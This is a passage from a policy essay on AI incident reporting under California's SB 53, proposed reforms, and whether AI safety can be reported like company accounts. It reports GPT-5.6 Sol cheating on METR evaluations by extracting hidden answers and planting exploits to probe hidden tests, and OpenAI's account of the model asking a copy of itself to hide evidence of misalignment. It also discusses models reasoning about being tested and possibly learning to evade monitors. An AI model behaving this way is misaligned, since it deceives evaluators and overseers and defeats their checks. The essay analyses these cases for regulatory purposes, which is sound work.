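State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Calvin argued that the earlier bill would have let the state start setting up compulsory audits sooner.

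Wiener may be right, but SB 1047 also limited reportable incidents to those that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which is close to the element of SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy. The audits would have been the bigger difference. An auditor inside OpenAI in the spring might have heard about the irregular activity, although a yearly visit could easily have fallen at the wrong time.

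Newsom's administration defends SB 53 as intentionally narrow, and there is good evidence for this. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that required transparency without giving the state regulatory control. According to a California State Assembly analysis from before its passage, lawmakers had narrowed the bill in several significant ways, including by dropping independent audits, "to address opposition concerns". Snow applied the definition that the legislature had passed.

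But people could easily have expected more. When Newsom signed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported that it required reports of critical incidents "such as cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems", and the July attack was both.

The fairest way to judge the reporting is by the purpose the state gives for it. Cal OES's page for developers calls mandatory reporting necessary to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues on carrying out the law, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence so that lawmakers neither rush into bad rules nor wait too long. By that standard, SB 53's incident reporting failed in July, because OpenAI had the kind of evidence lawmakers wanted and, on the state's reading, the law did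 not require the company to hand any of it over. The legislature may have chosen the law's definition deliberately, which would help explain the failure but would not make it less serious.

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The state takes suggestions through a form in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The form has fields for the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and for optional comments. It has no separate field for the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the definition at issue in July.

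### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53, according to Mission Local. The company had already explained the attack publicly, while other developers could stay silent about similar events. A reporting requirement for all developers would remove that disadvantage, so OpenAI has both commercial and safety reasons to support one.

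Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event could change what the government or the public believes about the risks, rather than when it caused harm or involved deception. They suggest including events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as cyberattack and biology, or reveal a failure of safety or security. The July attack meets all three criteria. They would keep these reports short, require longer ones for a narrower set of events, and let an agency revise the list as it learns more.

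This would produce more reports, but the number would be manageable. If all six large developers had as many losses of control as OpenAI reported, and each one required a notice, the state would receive about 480 short notices. Two officials could log those and follow up the strangest, though they could not investigate many. Singer and colleagues also list how to sort incident reports among California's early design choices, along with which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. They want the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can check it.

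On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas under consideration, including adding loss-of-control incidents to the law's definition and having an independent organisation verify the frameworks, release reports and risk assessments that developers file. The order also sped up two audit laws Newsom had signed, SB 813 and its companion AB 1405.

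The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, and its proposals go well beyond reporting. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing during training and before and after release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

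Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the changes that matter most for reporting:

- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical ones.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise.
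- It would consider assigning auditors to developers itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of what these proposals would change.

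| What happened | Relevant proposal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The law did not require a report of the July attack | Wider definition, 48-hour deadline | A report by about July 23, two days after OpenAI went public |
| OpenAI's apparent link to the hijacked German website stayed secret from May to September | Wider definition, 48-hour deadline | Notice months earlier, if OpenAI knew about it |
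| OpenAI kept May out of the METR and Redwood inquiry | Auditors chosen by the state, unredacted findings | Much harder for the company to exclude dates |
| Legislators could not tell whether companies were filing summaries | None of the headline proposals | No direct improvement |

The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline because most of the delay in 2026 came from events that developers did not have to report.

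The change in how auditors get their work may matter as much. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so the labs will keep working with them. The statement is more convincing because METR itself depends on the labs' cooperation. Having the state assign auditors would ease that pressure. A less helpful idea is to fund a public computing project with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Developers couldn't avoid the surcharge if audits were compulsory, but it would give them another reason to keep each audit small.

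Reporting the computing power used to automate AI development would give officials a number they could compare across reporting periods. That number would probably be harder to misrepresent than a statement that risk is acceptable, since computing produces bills and usage records. Developers would still have to decide which work counts as automating AI development, and without a shared definition their figures could differ as widely as those in the first disengagement reports.

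None of the governor's headline proposals sets minimum contents for the quarterly summary or requires officials to read it. Verification could help indirectly, because a vague summary does less damage if an outside organisation checks the risk assessment behind it and the findings reach someone who can act on them.

Nearly all of this needs new legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from December 7, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

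## Can AI safety be reported like company accounts?

The newsletter essay *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* argues that public oversight of AI should start with the reports listed companies already file. In the United States, these companies describe their main risks in an annual form called a 10-K, update investors in a quarterly 10-Q, and report major events on an 8-K. California's quarterly summaries and incident reports already follow a similar timetable, but they lack most of the features that let a reader compare two companies' accounts and catch mistakes.

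### What accounts rest on

Suppose a software company sells a licence for $100,000 in March, and the customer has until June to pay. Shared accounting rules determine when the company can count the sale as revenue, and an auditor can look up the contract. Because the company records everything in dollars, an investor can add this sale to ten thousand others and compare the total with a rival's. If the customer pays only $80,000, the company has to write off the other $20,000, and readers of the next report can see that the last one overstated what the customer would pay.

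Suppose an AI developer reports in March that the catastrophic risk from its internal agents is "low". Another developer might use "low" for a risk ten times as great. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine learning researchers have no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk. An auditor could check the test logs behind the rating, but not whether they justify it. And nothing is likely to happen by June that would show whether the developer was right.

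| What accounts have | Closest match in AI safety | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit, money | Operations for computing, hours for task length, nothing for overall risk | Partial |
| Shared rules on what to count | Legal definitions of a frontier model and an incident; developers mostly choose their own tests | Weak |
| Transactions that leave a trail | Cloud bills, access logs, test transcripts | Good, but the developer holds nearly all of it |
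| Later cash flows that expose errors | Incidents, and outsiders' attempts to beat the safeguards | Fair for common failures, very poor for catastrophes |

Outside testers can check some safety claims against common failures, much as auditors check accounts against cash. If a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of forbidden actions, and an outside tester gets 30 out of 100 past it, the claim was wrong. Catastrophes are too rare to check claims this way. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 per developer per quarter, a regulator would need about 30,000 quarters without one. Six developers would take 1,250 years to accumulate that many, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

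Accounts also contain guesses, such as a bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go bad, but these can be checked once the loans go bad or are repaid. The rules for making such guesses took a long time to develop. American companies began filing periodic reports in the 1930s, and the board that now writes their accounting standards was founded in 1973. AI regulators could similarly start collecting reports before they have good standards, though a standard for catastrophic risk may never be developed.

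### One model, three time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt at a common unit for what AI models can do. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of increasing length, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs; a model might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

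In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

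How METR scores those attempts greatly affects the time horizon it reports. Imagine ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. The model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If METR excludes the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

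The actual results for Sol were much further apart.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

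The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. This difference comes entirely from a scoring rule, and it equals roughly a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the later Claude Mythos.

A regulator could require every developer to use METR's standard method, which would make their figures comparable but not necessarily accurate. The method counts detected cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The figure is too high if METR missed some of the cheating and counted it as success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a standard would have to cover the prompts as well.

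A law might require stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. An official could not tell from METR's results whether Sol was above that threshold, because even the standard method's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

The official could still learn something from the evaluation. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" level. A careful official would accept METR's claim more readily than OpenAI's, and might decide that the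 amount of cheating was the most important finding.

### When a better figure is worse news

OpenAI detected incidents of bad behaviour by Sol during internal use and told METR about them, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

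A regulator would struggle to interpret reported counts of deception. If a developer reports 40 cases one quarter and two the next, its models may have become more honest or better at deceiving. METR saw Sol reason about the environment it was being tested in, so a developer could report a clean result in good faith and still be wrong.

An accountant would also object to METR's publication terms. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the teams informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions for them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

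### What a form could ask for now

Officials can ask developers for comparable figures on what they have and do long before anyone can measure their overall risk, but even these figures need careful definitions. In 2020, a presidential order required American federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI. According to Guha and colleagues, at best half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning system because it did not classify it as AI. Developers may likewise disagree about what counts as losing control of an AI system.

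The specimen quarterly report below has invented entries. The developer must give figures in the first part, entering a zero where it has nothing to report.

| Question | Entry | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train models this quarter | 4 × 10^26 operations | Cloud and electricity bills |
| Models in internal use at any time this quarter | 5, of which 2 unreleased | Access logs |
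| Times an agent entered a system it had no permission to use | 14 (11 in tests, 3 in ordinary work) | Security logs, interviews with staff |
| Share of internal agent sessions with a working monitor, averaged over the quarter | 91% | Monitoring logs |
| Staff who spend most of their time on safety | 120 | Payroll, job descriptions |

The second part asks for reasons and has no box for a score:

1. Which capability tests did the company start this quarter, including any it abandoned? What was the result under each scoring rule it considered?
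2. How serious does the company think the catastrophic risk from internal use is, and what evidence does that judgement depend on most?
3. What finding would change the judgement?
4. Who disagrees with it, inside or outside the company, and why?

An official with no training in AI could use the first part. If the 14 unauthorised entries followed three in the previous quarter, or if nearly one agent session in ten ran without a monitor, the official would know what to ask about. The second part needs an expert reader. Adding a box for the probability of a catastrophe would only make this part look easier to assess, because a developer could write 0.1% instead of 1% and nobody could show that the figure was wrong.

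None of the figures is perfect. Regulators would have to decide when a modified copy counts as a separate model, and a company could raise its number of safety staff by changing job titles. Computing is the easiest to define, but Guha and colleagues consider it a poor guide to ability, because better algorithms let smaller models do what only large ones could before. That is a good reason not to use computing alone to decide which models are dangerous, but a much weaker reason not to record it.

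The split between figures and reasons also fits the advice of Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommend that regulators begin mainly with broad principles, because safety practices are still new and detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Some requirements could be firm rules from the start, and more could follow later. But they also recommend that regulators and outsiders supervise developers closely, and that regulators urgently build up their own capacity. California's quarterly summary gives developers the freedom of broad principles but provides little of the recommended supervision.

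Registering tests in advance could strengthen the question about abandoned tests. Guha and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials in a public database. An AI developer would tell the regulator which test it planned to run, on what data and how it would score the answers. If it later left out a bad result or changed the scoring, the regulator would notice. Such a rule can fail, as it has in medicine. In one sample of trials that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55% broke the federal reporting rules. Late reports could draw penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials shied away from imposing them.

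### Is reporting the right tool?

The broadest attack on reporting laws came before any of them covered AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reviewed research on the information that lenders, doctors, online shops and the police must give people, and concluded that it regularly fails to help them decide. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". As Schwarcz (2024) summarizes it in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is that most people have little reason to read the information, can't understand it if they do, and can't use it to make a better decision. He thinks they are too pessimistic.

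Most of this argument doesn't apply to reports on AI risk. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about a person who faces an unfamiliar choice, perhaps once in a lifetime, whereas a regulator can pay someone to read the same six companies' reports every quarter. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the related point in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that governments depend on compulsory information, such as tax returns, greenhouse gas reports and the reports that large financial institutions send to the Federal Reserve. Tax returns are his best example, because the tax authorities can check them and demand more money. The reports to the Federal Reserve are a weaker example, because Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 while under its supervision.

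Their political argument, that disclosure laws can drive out better regulation, is harder to dismiss. According to The Regulatory Review essay, lawmakers often adopt these laws as a compromise and leave stronger options unexamined. Another critic in The Regulatory Review calls disclosure a "fig leaf". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful response and what would help.

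SB 53 was such a compromise, but it followed the veto of a stricter bill, so the realistic alternative may have been no law at all. California still proposed much stronger measures about a year later.

Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works best when readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. They cite food labels as a case where verification is lacking. After American regulators stopped random sampling, the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels depended largely on the food industry. Company accounts may work better because shareholders can sue over false statements and analysts explain the figures, but neither group can see a confidential summary of AI risk.

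They are less hostile to AI reporting than this suggests, partly because they use "disclosure" only for information given to the public. They call reporting to the government "registration" and think it is most clearly useful when an official will make a decision based on it. California's quarterly summary does badly on that test because the office that receives it has almost nothing to decide. But they recommend independent audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors, and a system for reporting harmful events, on the grounds that companies learn about new risks before the government does.

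Some of their scepticism also looks dated. In 2024 they doubted that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons, because Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those in a widely reported study. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. This is the company's own classification and doesn't prove that anyone could use the models to build a weapon, but it makes a regulator's interest in the subject easier to justify.

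Kolt and colleagues are the most optimistic, because they would send different information to different readers. Cybersecurity agencies could receive information about hacking, and biosecurity agencies could receive information about pathogens. The government would see the full report, while rival developers and outside experts might see a version that doesn't name the company. To persuade companies to take part, they suggest legal protection for what a company reports, or a deposit that it gets back gradually if it cooperates in good faith. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to such a system, but they also want penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting.

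They admit that the facts are hard to sort. They would share safeguards with rivals and show what makes the product good only to the government, but a method of making a model follow instructions fits both categories. Sharing could also have side effects. Guha and colleagues cite a study which found that requiring filling stations to publish petrol prices weakened competition between them. Safety reports contain no prices, so this risk is probably small, but details of a rival's unreleased models could be commercially useful.

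The main disagreement is about governments' capacity to handle the reports. Kolt and colleagues say that governments will need significant time and talent before they can do this well. Guha and colleagues doubt that the talent is available, noting that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. A state that can't hire specialists could still get some use from the first part of the specimen form, but very little from the second.

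### What reporting costs

Writing reports takes time from people who could be improving safeguards. If ten people spent two weeks on each quarterly report, they would spend 80 weeks of work a year. At $500,000 a year per person, that is about $770,000, or less than 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. The loss of specialists' time is a stronger objection than this small cost, since a developer may have only a few people who understand its monitoring well. A well-run company could fill in much of the specimen form from logs and payroll records it already keeps. A fixed schedule also avoids one of Guha and colleagues' worries, that paperwork for each new version would delay updates that fix flaws.

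A leak could do more damage. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers give the government, among other items, a list of known weaknesses in the software they use, which would be very useful to an attacker. Guha and colleagues warn that companies and financial analysts have used public records laws to obtain other firms' secrets. The state laws already exempt the summaries from public records requests, but a hacker could still steal them. A regulator could reduce the danger by collecting only the number and severity of the weaknesses and sending someone to read the details at the company's offices. The figures in the specimen form would embarrass a developer if they leaked, but they wouldn't help anyone steal a model.

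Reports can also make people feel safer than they are. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and the people they advised felt less comfortable rejecting it. Sol's evaluation is a more direct warning. On June 26, METR listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal models among the positive signs. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR was discussing whether OpenAI would notice dangerous tendencies in a model, not whether it could contain its agents, but a busy official could easily have missed the difference.

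But officials who receive no report may be complacent too, and they have less information to correct them. Regulators can also discourage false comfort by asking a developer to report dissent and the evidence that would change its conclusions. That helps only if the developer answers honestly. A regulator that can't verify the answers should treat a reassuring report as the company's opinion, and probably shouldn't cancel an inspection because of it.

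Duplicate duties are the easiest burden to reduce. Once the New York and Illinois laws apply in full, six large developers on the default schedule will send the three states 72 summaries a year. Because the laws use nearly the same words, a developer can probably send the same document to all three states, so only 24 of the 72 would be distinct. The extra copies still increase the risk of a leak. If each state's office had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak across the three would be nearly 6%.

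Separate definitions and forms would cause more problems. If California counted every unauthorised entry by an agent and New York counted only those that happened outside tests, the developer in the specimen would report 14 to California and three to New York, and each state might think the other had been misled. The states could agree on a common form without waiting for Congress. Sending the reports to a single federal office would reduce the copying further, but nobody else would notice if that office stopped reading them.
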